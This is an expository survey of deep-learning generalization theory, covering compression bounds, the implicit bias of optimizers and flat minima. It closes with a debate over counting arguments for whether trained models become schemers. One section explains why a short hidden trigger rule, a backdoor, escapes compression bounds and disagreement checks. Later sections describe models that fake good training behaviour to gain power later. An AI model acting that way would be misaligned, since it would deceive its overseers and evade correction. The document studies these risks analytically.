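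Another recent bound concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model is trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a teacher from a language model with 4 billion parameters. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher while changing very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The description covers only these changes, because the base model existed beforehand. For example, with an update of 5,000 bits and 450,000 training tasks, the simple formula would limit the gap to about 6 percentage points.

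The bounds apply directly to the student's accuracy, the share of tasks it solves. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The student kept between 84% and 97% of the teacher's accuracy. This guarantee is useful to a developer who is willing to deploy the student on tasks from the training distribution. Zhu and colleagues note that it fails under distribution shift unless labelled examples from the new distribution are available. It also requires that the base model did not already learn from the same tasks, which may be hard to rule out when they come from public collections.

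Few of these guarantees cover the network a developer originally trained. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) obtain guarantees that do, using a version of the surrogate method that Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy used to defend uniform convergence. They bound the error of a simpler surrogate, then measure how often it disagrees with the original network on extra, unlabelled data. If the two networks give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the original's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. The table shows their results for two image classifiers, with 99% confidence.

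| Surrogate | Bound on original's error, digits | Bound on original's error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Stochastic network (PAC-Bayes) | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Network trained on a random subset of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| *Measured test error of the original* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

The best bounds come from the surrogate trained on the random subset, because the rest of the training data was not used to train it and so serves as an ordinary test set. Results for language models are mixed. On a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the small model DistilBERT had a measured loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a measured loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152.

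In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive a bound that depends on how many internal features a language model uses on held-out text. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the finished model would give a tighter bound. Developers who want to know a model's average error should usually just test it. The main reason to study compression bounds is that they might explain why the error is low.

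### Whether a short description explains generalization

Wilson believes that they do, and writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with larger penalties on its higher-order terms. It can fit even pure noise, and it behaves much like the scaled polynomials that Lavie and colleagues studied. On this view, deep networks have a similar soft preference for compressible solutions, and compression bounds show why such a preference leads to good generalization.

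Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree, and extend their objection about small norms to description length. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of any single model to generalization, and they argue that a model's description length is not fixed, because a model with a short description under one code can have a long one under another. In their view, compression bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to have short codes, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

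The derivation does give a theorem about individual models. Once someone has fixed a code, any model with a short string has a small gap, whatever the distribution of the data. But the proof uses only the length of the model's string. Someone could pick a network with a trillion arbitrary weights before the data arrive and assign it the single bit 0, and its guarantee would be as tight as any in the class. The proof works because at most 2^b models can have strings of b bits, so a short string shows that the model belongs to a small set chosen in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues are therefore right that the guarantee comes from the size of the set and not from the simplicity of its members.

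The choice of encoding matters less as the amount of data grows. A program written in one general-purpose language can run in another if an interpreter is placed in front of it, so description lengths in the two languages differ by at most the interpreter's length. An interpreter of 10,000 bits could add as much as 26 percentage points to the bound with 50,000 examples, but only about 0.04 points with 20 billion. The choice of language can therefore decide whether a bound for a small image classifier is informative, but it hardly matters for a large language model, as long as the encoding is reasonable.

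Wilson's claim about benign overfitting depends on what the term means. Wilson uses it for a model that can fit noise but still generalizes on structured data. Compression bounds account for this because real labels allow a short description and random labels do not. They cannot establish the stronger property that Bartlett and colleagues used the term for, which is that a model fits noisy labels and still predicts almost as well as possible.

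Suppose, for example, that a random 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong. A model that fits every label must record which ones are wrong, which takes about 0.47 bits per example, so its description grows in proportion to the data. However many examples there are, the lowest upper bound on its error is 40% from the simple formula and 28% from a sharper version for models with zero training error. The best possible error is 10%, and a benign overfitter comes close to it. The bound allows for each recorded wrong label to cause errors on any input, whereas the theorem on linear regression shows where the fitted noise goes and why it does little harm.

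Wilson points out that in double descent, larger models past the interpolation threshold can fit the data equally well and compress better. The bound can therefore fall along with the test error, which is an advantage over parameter counting. But computing the bound requires first training the models and measuring their compressed size, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger models are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions. Finzi and colleagues likewise say that their results do not explain why the complexity of language models is low.

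*Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2025) further objects that the complexity term in the 2022 bounds stayed almost flat as the training set grew. One would not expect this of a measure that reflects the difficulty of the learning problem. If a bound is tight only because the compressed network has a large training error, it may measure the quality of the compression scheme rather than why the original network generalizes.

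Wilson is right that the older theory is more compatible with deep learning than the first reactions to the random-label experiment suggested. Compression bounds explain why a compressible network that fits its data will generalize, but not why training finds such networks, which is the larger part of what needs explaining.

### A rule too short and too rare to register

For safety, the more serious limitation would remain even if the bounds were perfectly tight. Suppose a language model has a billion parameters, can be described with one bit per parameter, and was trained on 20 billion examples. If, for simplicity, we treat the examples as independent and the loss as an error rate, the bound on the gap between training and test error is about 13 percentage points.

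An added rule that makes the model misbehave on a certain trigger could take only a thousand bits to describe. That is 125 characters of plain text, enough for a trigger phrase and a brief instruction. The rule can be this short because the model already has the abilities it needs to carry out the instruction. The trigger might appear in only one input in a billion.

The description grows from 1,000,000,000 bits to 1,000,001,000, which raises the bound on the gap by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. The training error rises by about one in a billion, or not at all if the trigger never appears in the training data. The overall bound therefore barely changes, and the true error also rises by only one in a billion. Yet a system that handles a billion requests a day would misbehave about once a day, and much more often if someone who knew the trigger used it.

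Current methods are no more sensitive than this calculation suggests. When Finzi and colleagues store every weight in four bits, the description has the same length with or without the rule. In requential coding, the student might never learn a rule that its teacher almost never displays. The bound would then cover a harmless student while the developer deployed the teacher. Bazinet and colleagues' method does cover the deployed network, but two networks that differ on one input in a billion will almost certainly agree on every input in the comparison set. Even if they agree on all of 10,000 inputs, the method can only bound the rate of disagreement below about one in 2,200, with 99% confidence.

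A compression bound might exclude a rare rule if the whole description were too short to contain one, but a billion-bit description always has room. Finding a hidden trigger therefore requires other methods. These theorems also don't address whether short descriptions favour some goals over others.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Someone deliberately added the rule in the trigger example, but ordinary training also leaves behaviour undetermined on inputs the training data don't cover. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a tiny artificial language. Its sentences are strings of a's and b's, such as "aaabbb", that follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's must match, and no a may follow a b.

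A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability and affects neither the training loss nor the test loss. A model could still obey the first rule by adding two b's.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on the language in the usual way, and it followed the first rule on such prompts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. They then trained two more versions, one with additional helpful examples and one with additional examples designed to mislead. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they followed the rule on the unfamiliar prompts.

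The same problem arises when the unusual prompts are merely very rare. Reizinger and colleagues study a mathematical model of in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They start with a distribution that has this ability and prove that another distribution can be arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence and still give the wrong answer on sufficiently long prompts. Longer prompts of a particular kind are less probable, so changing the answer on them affects the average less.

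Two networks with different weights can give identical answers to every input, yet further training on the same data may change them in different ways. A developer who fine-tunes both could therefore end up with two models that behave differently, although no test of the originals' answers could have distinguished them. Reizinger and colleagues attribute such differences, and the 43.7% success rate, to inductive biases, which influence the solution training reaches when several have the same loss.

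## Implicit bias: which solution gradient descent picks when many fit

Compression bounds don't explain why training finds a compressible network among the many that fit the data equally well. Part of the answer must lie in the optimizer. Its implicit bias is its tendency to reach certain solutions because of how it updates the weights, even though no term in the loss favors them. Researchers have worked out this bias exactly for a few kinds of model, the simplest being linear regression.

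### Least squares

Suppose a linear model with weights w predicts w·x for an input x, and training minimizes half the sum of squared errors on n examples. The gradient of this loss is

Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so if the weights start at zero, they always remain a weighted sum of the training inputs. The same is true of SGD, which uses only some of the examples at each step.

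When many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to one of them, w\*. Let v be any other exact fit. Both give the same predictions on the training inputs, so (v − w\*)·xᵢ = 0 for every i, which means that v − w\* is at right angles to every training input. It is therefore also at right angles to w\*, which is a weighted sum of those inputs. By Pythagoras's theorem,

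‖v‖² = ‖w\*‖² + ‖v − w\*‖²

so v is longer than w\*. Gradient descent has found the minimum-norm solution, although the loss never mentions the norm.

The solution depends on choices that may look unimportant, such as the starting weights and the units of each feature. With a single example, x = (1, 2) and y = 5, gradient descent from zero reaches the weights (1, 2), which predict 1 for the new input (1, 0). Starting from (2, −1), it reaches (3, 1), which fits the example equally well but predicts 3. Recording the second feature in units a tenth as large changes its value to 20, and gradient descent from zero then predicts about 0.01. The bias is towards weights that are small given how the data are described, so it helps only if that description suits the problem.

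### Maximum margin

Classifiers usually minimize the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)), or its multi-class version, cross-entropy. The label y is +1 or −1, and the loss approaches zero but never reaches it as the score y w·x grows. If some linear classifier separates the two classes, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction affects which class the model predicts.

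Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the separating boundary farthest from its nearest training example. The theorem requires separable data, a smooth loss with an exponential tail and a small enough fixed step size. Unlike the result for least squares, it holds from any starting point.

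The exponential tail matters because each example's effect on the weight update is roughly proportional to exp(−score). If two examples have scores of 10 and 20, the first has about 22,000 times the effect of the second. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 40, and the ratio is about 485 million. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary influence its direction. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed that the result fails for losses with heavier tails.

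Gradient descent converges slowly to the maximum-margin direction. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the distance from that direction falls only as 1/ln t. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. For linear models with an exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues improved the rate to ln t/√t by taking larger steps as the gradient shrinks.

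This slow drift may explain why a deep network can become more accurate on held-out data while its loss on that data rises. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Some of the improvement in error came when almost no training errors remained. Larger weights make a network more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A developer who stopped training when the held-out loss began to rise would have kept a less accurate network.

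According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), the maximum-margin theorem explains generalization when combined with standard bounds for classifiers with large margins. But the maximum margin can still be small, because its size depends on the data. With more input dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate even random labels. Gradient descent then converges to the maximum-margin separator for those labels, which does no better than chance on new data.

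*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to deep networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Networks of rectified linear units have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), in which case L is the number of layers. Doubling every weight in such a three-layer network makes its output eight times as large. To compare networks fairly, Lyu and Li divide the lowest score on any training example by the size of the weights raised to the power L.

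Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this normalized margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, but such points need not maximize it. For rectified linear units, the proof also assumes infinitely small steps.

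The margin grows slowly here too. On handwritten digits, a network trained at a constant learning rate had a normalized margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to 0.0012, but by then the training loss was below 10^−800, too small for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic to represent. Soudry and colleagues add that researchers know what a preference for small weights implies about the network's function only in special cases.

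### Low rank, at the cost of any norm

Implicit bias looks different in matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a table from a few known entries. One example is predicting how viewers would rate films they haven't seen. The task is feasible if the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of a few patterns. The table's singular values measure the strength of these patterns, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

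A simple network for this task represents the table as a product of two or more weight matrices. Gradient descent with small initial weights tends to find a low-rank table even when nothing limits the rank. An earlier conjecture was that it minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 100 × 100 tables of rank 5 and 10. With plenty of known entries, gradient descent came close to the minimum nuclear norm. With fewer, it found a table with a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-norm solution but a lower effective rank (a continuous version of rank), and products of three or four matrices recovered the original table more accurately than products of two.

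They also found out why depth matters. In a product of N matrices, each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its current size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. For a single matrix the exponent is zero, so size makes no difference. If one singular value is ten times as large as another and the loss has the same gradient with respect to both, the larger grows 10 times as fast with two matrices, about 22 times with three and about 32 times with four. Strong patterns therefore grow large while weak ones are still near zero.

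Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then proved that in some cases no norm at all can describe the preference. Their example is a 2 × 2 table with one missing entry, w:

| | |
|---|---|
| w | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Setting w = 0 minimizes the nuclear norm and the other usual matrix norms, and makes both singular values 1. The table has rank 2 for every value of w, but it gets closer to rank 1 as w grows. At w = 100, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01. As gradient descent fits the known entries, it drives w towards infinity with probability at least one half over the random starting weights. Every norm then grows without limit, while the effective rank falls towards 1. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and balanced starting weights.

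Razin and Cohen suggest that rank describes the bias better than norms do, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) extends the theory to a class of nonlinear networks. Their example also warns that arguments from simplicity depend on how simplicity is defined. A small norm and a low rank are both reasonable definitions of a simple table, but choosing a small norm fills the gap with 0, while choosing a low rank fills it with an arbitrarily large number.

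### Flat minima

Another account of implicit bias is based on the shape of the loss around a solution. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks generalize better at flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. Many researchers believe that the noise in SGD's small batches keeps it from settling in sharp minima. Researchers usually measure sharpness as the largest curvature of the loss in any direction.

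Arora and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent with little or no randomness can also generalize, so noise is not the only possible cause. Step size has a similar effect. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, which brings the weights closer only if λ is below 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 20.

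*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) objects that a minimum's sharpness can change while the function the network computes stays the same. In a network of rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged. For example, a network with one hidden unit and weights u and v outputs uvx when u and x are positive. If its only training example is x = 1, y = 1, any positive weights with uv = 1 fit perfectly, and the sharpness of half the squared error is u² + v². This is 2 when both weights are 1, but about 100 when they are 10 and 0.1. Both networks compute the same function, so they generalize equally well. The volume of the flat region doesn't distinguish minima either, because for such networks it is infinite around every minimum.

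The objection shows that sharpness alone cannot determine generalization, but not that ordinary training produces badly unbalanced layers. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) defends flatness on those grounds. In practice, sharpness and test error are strongly correlated, and methods designed to find flat regions improve accuracy on many tasks.

Galli, Fox and colleagues (*Flatland*, ICML 2026) show that training can also reach regions that are too flat. They trained image classifiers with squared-error loss, using a method they developed to choose very large step sizes while still ensuring convergence. Some runs reached regions where the sharpness was exactly 2/K, with K the number of classes, which is the lowest possible value because changing the constants in the output layer always affects the loss by at least that much.

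Those runs stalled near random-guessing accuracy because the hidden layers received almost no gradient, according to MCML's *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), a summary from the Munich research centre where three of the researchers work. Runs that passed through slightly sharper regions often reached low training loss and high test accuracy. Limiting the step size to K made failed runs succeed.

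The experiments used only 5,000 images at a time and no random batches. The flattest points also appear to be saddle points, where the network has not yet fitted the data, while the original hypothesis compares solutions that fit it. The finding shows that flatness alone is a poor target, but it doesn't refute that hypothesis. EleutherAI, a research group, was similarly disappointed by a related measure, the volume of the region around a network's weights in which its outputs barely change. On a small arithmetic task, networks with similar volumes differed in how well they learned, and the group doubts that any single measure of complexity can capture a network's inductive bias.

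### Accurate on average, fragile under attack

A bias that lowers average error can make a model less safe. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks. The inputs have d dimensions and fall into k clusters, whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. All inputs in a cluster share a label, so there is no label noise.

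Lyu and Li's theorem describes the networks that training can converge to. If there are at least k(ln d)² training examples, enough for every cluster to be represented, then with high probability every such network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, however wide it is. A robust network also exists. It has one hidden unit per cluster, which responds only to inputs from that cluster, and changing the network's answer requires moving an input by more than √d/8.

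Gradient descent does not find this robust network. The networks it converges to respond to all k cluster directions, so an attacker can move an input slightly along each one and the effects add up. With a million dimensions and 1,000 clusters at right angles, a typical input has length 1,000. A shift of about 32 changes the answer of a linear classifier that responds to all the cluster directions, while the robust network withstands any shift of up to 125. For the trained networks, the shift needed to change the answer is at most of order √(d/k) if both labels have a sizable share of the clusters.

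The same shift, added or subtracted according to the label, works on almost every input and on every network that training might converge to. An attacker therefore needs only the data distribution, not the model's weights.

In the earlier results on benign overfitting, the vulnerability came from fitted noise, so cleaner labels would have helped, but here every label is already correct. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, smooth fitting requires many parameters, yet even unlimited width doesn't help here, because the optimizer selects a fragile solution when a robust one is available. Lyu and Li found that longer training made their image classifiers more robust. That is compatible with Frei and colleagues' theorem, since the distance to the boundary can grow during training and still end up far below what another network would achieve. The theorem covers only two-layer networks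 and well-separated clusters, so it doesn't show that this mechanism makes larger networks fragile.

### Adam, Muon and the gap between theorem and practice

Few developers train large models with plain gradient descent. Adam, the most common alternative, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update's singular values are all about equal.

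*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that Adam and Muon are both biased towards large margins, but the margin is defined differently for each optimizer. For gradient descent, it is the size of the scores relative to the overall length of the weights. For Adam, it is relative to the largest single weight, and for Muon, to a norm based on the largest singular value of each weight matrix. The theorems require a learning rate that falls over time.

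The choice of optimizer can change what a model predicts. Suppose a linear classifier has one training example, (3, 1), with a positive label. The direction with the largest margin is (3, 1) by gradient descent's measure and (1, 1) by Adam's. On the new input (1, −2), the first direction gives a score of 1 and the second gives −1, so the two models give opposite answers even though both fit the training example perfectly.

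The theorem for Adam leaves out a small constant that practical versions include to avoid dividing by zero. The practical version of Muon includes a similar constant and approximates its adjustment with a fixed number of iterations. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) shows that, on linear classification problems, this version converges to the same kind of margin as gradient descent, not the margin Muon favours in theory. Removing the constant doesn't always restore the theoretical bias, but letting the number of iterations grow slowly during training can.

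Weight decay also changes which solution training picks, because it stops the weights from growing without limit. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that Muon with a common form of weight decay implicitly minimizes the loss subject to a limit on each weight matrix's largest singular value. This setting is closer to how developers use Muon, but many solutions can still satisfy the limit.

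Language models depart even further from the theorems in their architecture and training. Transformers are not homogeneous, since their attention weights don't scale as a power of the parameters. The margin argument also requires the model to get every training example right, which never happens in pretraining because text is partly unpredictable. It might happen when fine-tuning on a small set of examples, but progress toward the limit grows only with ln t, and developers usually stop long before the model could get close. In reinforcement learning, the model's own outputs determine what it trains on, so there is no fixed set of labelled examples on which to define a margin.

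Litman and Guo's theory avoids some of these restrictions, since it covers most architectures and lets a network's features change during training. For squared loss, they prove that one matrix converts the changes in a network's training outputs into the changes in its outputs on any chosen set of new inputs. In a small experiment, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991. But the matrix depends on the network's gradients for both sets of inputs throughout the training run. Computing the matrix for a new input requires having that input, and anyone who has the input can run the network on it instead. The relation may not be exact for other losses, including the cross-entropy used for language models. The theory is therefore better at explaining how a particular run generalized than at predicting which solution the next run will find.

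It does lead to a practical change to Adam. The modified optimizer updates a weight only if the gradients from a batch's examples agree well enough in direction. In a batch of 65, the average gradient for that weight must exceed an eighth of the standard deviation of the examples' gradients. Litman and Guo tested this by training a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on pairs of answers labelled with human preferences, after swapping 30% of the labels. The model correctly ranked 64.1% of pairs in clean test data, compared with 56.6% after ordinary training. This is a promising way to reduce the harm from noisy feedback, though the theory assumes that new examples come from the training distribution.

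### From weights to goals

Sterkenburg and colleagues split the usual explanation of why deep networks generalize into three steps: the optimizer has a bias, the bias favours simple models, and simple models generalize. The theorems on norms, margins and rank prove the first step in special cases. An argument about a model's goals would also have to connect one of these quantities to what the model is trying to achieve, and no known result does this.

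Suppose one network answers questions honestly, another gives the answers its evaluators want to hear, and both fit every training example. If Lyu and Li's theorem applied, training would tend to favour networks that reach the required scores with smaller weights. Nobody has shown whether answering honestly takes smaller weights than telling evaluators what they want to hear, and the answer might depend on the architecture or on whether the developer uses Adam or Muon.

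## The argument that most well-trained networks would be schemers

No known theorem connects the optimizer's implicit bias to a model's goals, so some researchers have tried to judge the risk of misaligned goals by counting possible goals. Many goals would lead a capable model to behave well in training, but few of them match what its developers intended. If training selects among these goals roughly at random, a well-behaved model probably has an unintended one.

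*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines this argument in detail. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that understands how its training works and performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose a model wants to fill the world with copies of one poem. If it pursued this openly, its developers would retrain it, so its best plan may be to give the answers they want until it can act freely. A model with a quite different goal could reason the same way.

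The strict version of the argument starts from the claim that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can earn it with almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode, which is roughly the period over which training rewards the model. In that sense, more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward, so SGD will probably select a schemer if nothing else favours one side.

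Carlsmith prefers a looser version, called the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, assuming scheming is a good strategy. Without a reason to think training avoids all of them, the possibility that it produces a schemer deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

Carlsmith's own estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25%, for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation, and was trained with standard methods. Two of the reasons it is not higher are that schemers must do extra reasoning, which could hurt their performance, and that training might keep changing a model's goals even while the model does what training rewards. Carlsmith also warns that comparing how many goals would lead to scheming with how many would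 not can neglect how strongly training selects among them.

### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside its training set. More networks therefore overfit than generalize, so SGD should select one that overfits.

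They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. If training were equally likely to produce any of these functions, the chance of getting more than half of the remaining problems right would be about 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on this task generalize. The same reasoning implies that wider networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more functions, but with suitably scaled training settings they usually generalize better.

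One could escape the parallel if networks that fit the data but fail on new inputs didn't exist, or lay far from anywhere SGD goes. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that rules this out. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained networks to do well on a training set and badly on a separate "poison" set from the same distribution. The loss was

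(1 − β) · average of −ln p over training examples + β · average of −ln(1 − p) over poison examples

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and β is the share of poison examples in each batch. Unlike in the random-label experiment, every training label is correct, so the same training set allows both good and bad solutions.

The main task was to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral. Ordinary SGD fitted the training set perfectly and reached 98.5% accuracy on test data. Poisoned training, starting from points along SGD's path, found nearby networks that fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. On photographs of house numbers, test accuracy was 97.1% with ordinary training and 28.2% with poisoned training, although both networks started from the same weights and fitted every training image.

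Bad solutions were therefore easy to reach, but SGD still avoided them. This refutes the inference that SGD will probably find a function of a certain kind because more functions of that kind fit the data. An argument for scheming that relies on this inference also fails, unless goals differ from a network's other properties in some relevant way.

### Equal chances for what?

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possible outcome the same probability without a reason to favour some over others. The rule works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. But if we apply it to all the orientations in which a die could come to rest, it predicts that dice will often balance on a corner.

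*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Choosing the chord's two ends at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2, while choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. All three methods treat the possibilities as equally likely, but they divide them up differently.

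The probability that an AI system is a schemer also depends on how the possibilities are divided. Giving every goal that fits the training data an equal chance makes scheming almost certain. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that training might produce, and giving each an equal chance makes the probability of scheming 25%, which matches Carlsmith's estimate only by coincidence. Giving "schemer" and "not a schemer" equal chances makes it 50%.

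The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying the principle only to fundamental quantities, those that explain the others. This restriction might preserve the argument about goals without also predicting overfitting. If a model had a separate "goal slot" that its planning machinery used, its goal would explain its behaviour, and assigning equal chances to goals might make sense even though assigning them to behaviours does not.

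Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such slots. Machinery that could serve any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep a great deal of information that is useless for the current one. They regard a goal as a convenient summary of behaviour rather than its cause. They think no precise fact determines whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

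This is a reasonable objection to equal chances for goals, but it leaves part of the safety problem in place. Whatever one thinks about goals, one model may keep following instructions when nobody can correct it, while another may not. The developer still needs to know which behaviour training produces in situations that weren't part of training.

In the discussion of the 2026 post, one commenter grants that no way of dividing up the possibilities is uniquely correct, but argues that almost every reasonable way gives friendly goals a tiny share. The post's author replies that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily. The author still accepts counting as weak evidence, which seems right when we know nothing about the selection process. But we know a good deal about SGD, so evidence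 about what it selects should outweigh the count.

### Counting weight settings

Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things in their parallel argument. SGD adjusts weights, and many weight settings can compute the same function, so he argued that the count should be over weight settings or the algorithms they implement. Counting functions leads to a false prediction about overfitting, but in his view this shows only that functions are the wrong unit to count.

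Another commenter illustrated the difference with a computer program. Suppose a network is a file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A program that stores the training data in a table might need half the file. The other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 such files. A program that solves the task with a simple algorithm might need only one kilobyte, which leaves 7,992,000 bits for comments that never run. That gives 2^7,992,000 files, far more than there are with a table, even though all the files with the simple algorithm compute the same function.

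Unused weights in a network can act like those comments. Counting weight settings can then predict that networks generalize, so the parallel with overfitting no longer refutes counting arguments in general. The prediction is strongest for test data that resemble the training data. A program that behaves sensibly in training but does something else in use must contain code to tell the two apart. This code may be long if the inputs look alike, but it could be very short if, for example, checking the date is enough.

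Counting this way also makes the number of possible goals irrelevant to whether schemers outnumber honest programs. Suppose a scheming program has a slot of b bits for its goal, and any contents of the slot lead to the same behaviour in training. There are 2^b possible goals, but a program with one particular goal has b fewer free bits and so only 2^(−b) as many variants, and the two factors cancel. If the code for scheming takes s bits besides the slot and an honest program needs c bits to specify the intended goal, with everything else equal, schemers outnumber honest programs by a factor of 2^(c−s), which depends only on the two description lengths. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post likewise described counting and simplicity as two forms of the same argument.

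One of the post's authors answered Hubinger that the correct calculation weights each setting by its probability under the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting weights. The author would not call this a counting argument, because it doesn't assume that all settings are equally likely. The disagreement is largely about words. The two sides are closer on the substance, since Hubinger agrees that researchers don't yet understand the space of weights well enough to do such a count effectively.

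### A schemer passes the test that an overfitter fails

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but replied that one failed prediction does not show that SGD disfavours scheming. A network that overfits gives wrong answers on held-out data, so decades of good test results are strong evidence that SGD avoids such networks. But a schemer would try to answer the held-out questions correctly too, so good test results are about as likely from a schemer as from an honest model and are little evidence for either.

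Belrose and Pope make a stronger case against the strict counting argument than for their conclusion that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming removes one reason to expect it, but doesn't show that scheming is that unlikely. They briefly offer separate reasons for their conclusion, based on the kinds of function networks tend to learn.

A reader of their post offers more direct evidence about goals. In a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than collect the coin. Moving the coin to a random place in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A vast number of strange strategies would also have matched those episodes, but training found the intended one.

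The example shows that a few well-chosen cases can correct a wrong goal when the goal affects behaviour in training. Another commenter objects that the game-playing agent could not scheme. A capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, whatever its long-term goal, so moving the coin would not reveal or correct that goal. More varied training should therefore help most if it comes before a model understands its situation well enough to scheme.

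### Does SGD find functions in proportion to their volume?

The version of the count that survives these objections measures weight-space volume, the share of all weight settings, under a stated distribution, that produce a given behaviour. Unlike a count of goals, this volume is well defined once we fix the distribution. But it predicts the outcome of training only if SGD tends to reach behaviours in proportion to their volume.

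Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They compared the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends at a particular function with the probability of getting that function by drawing weights at random and keeping only networks that fit the training set. The second procedure is Bayesian sampling, with the distribution of starting weights as the prior. Direct sampling would take far too long, so they used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

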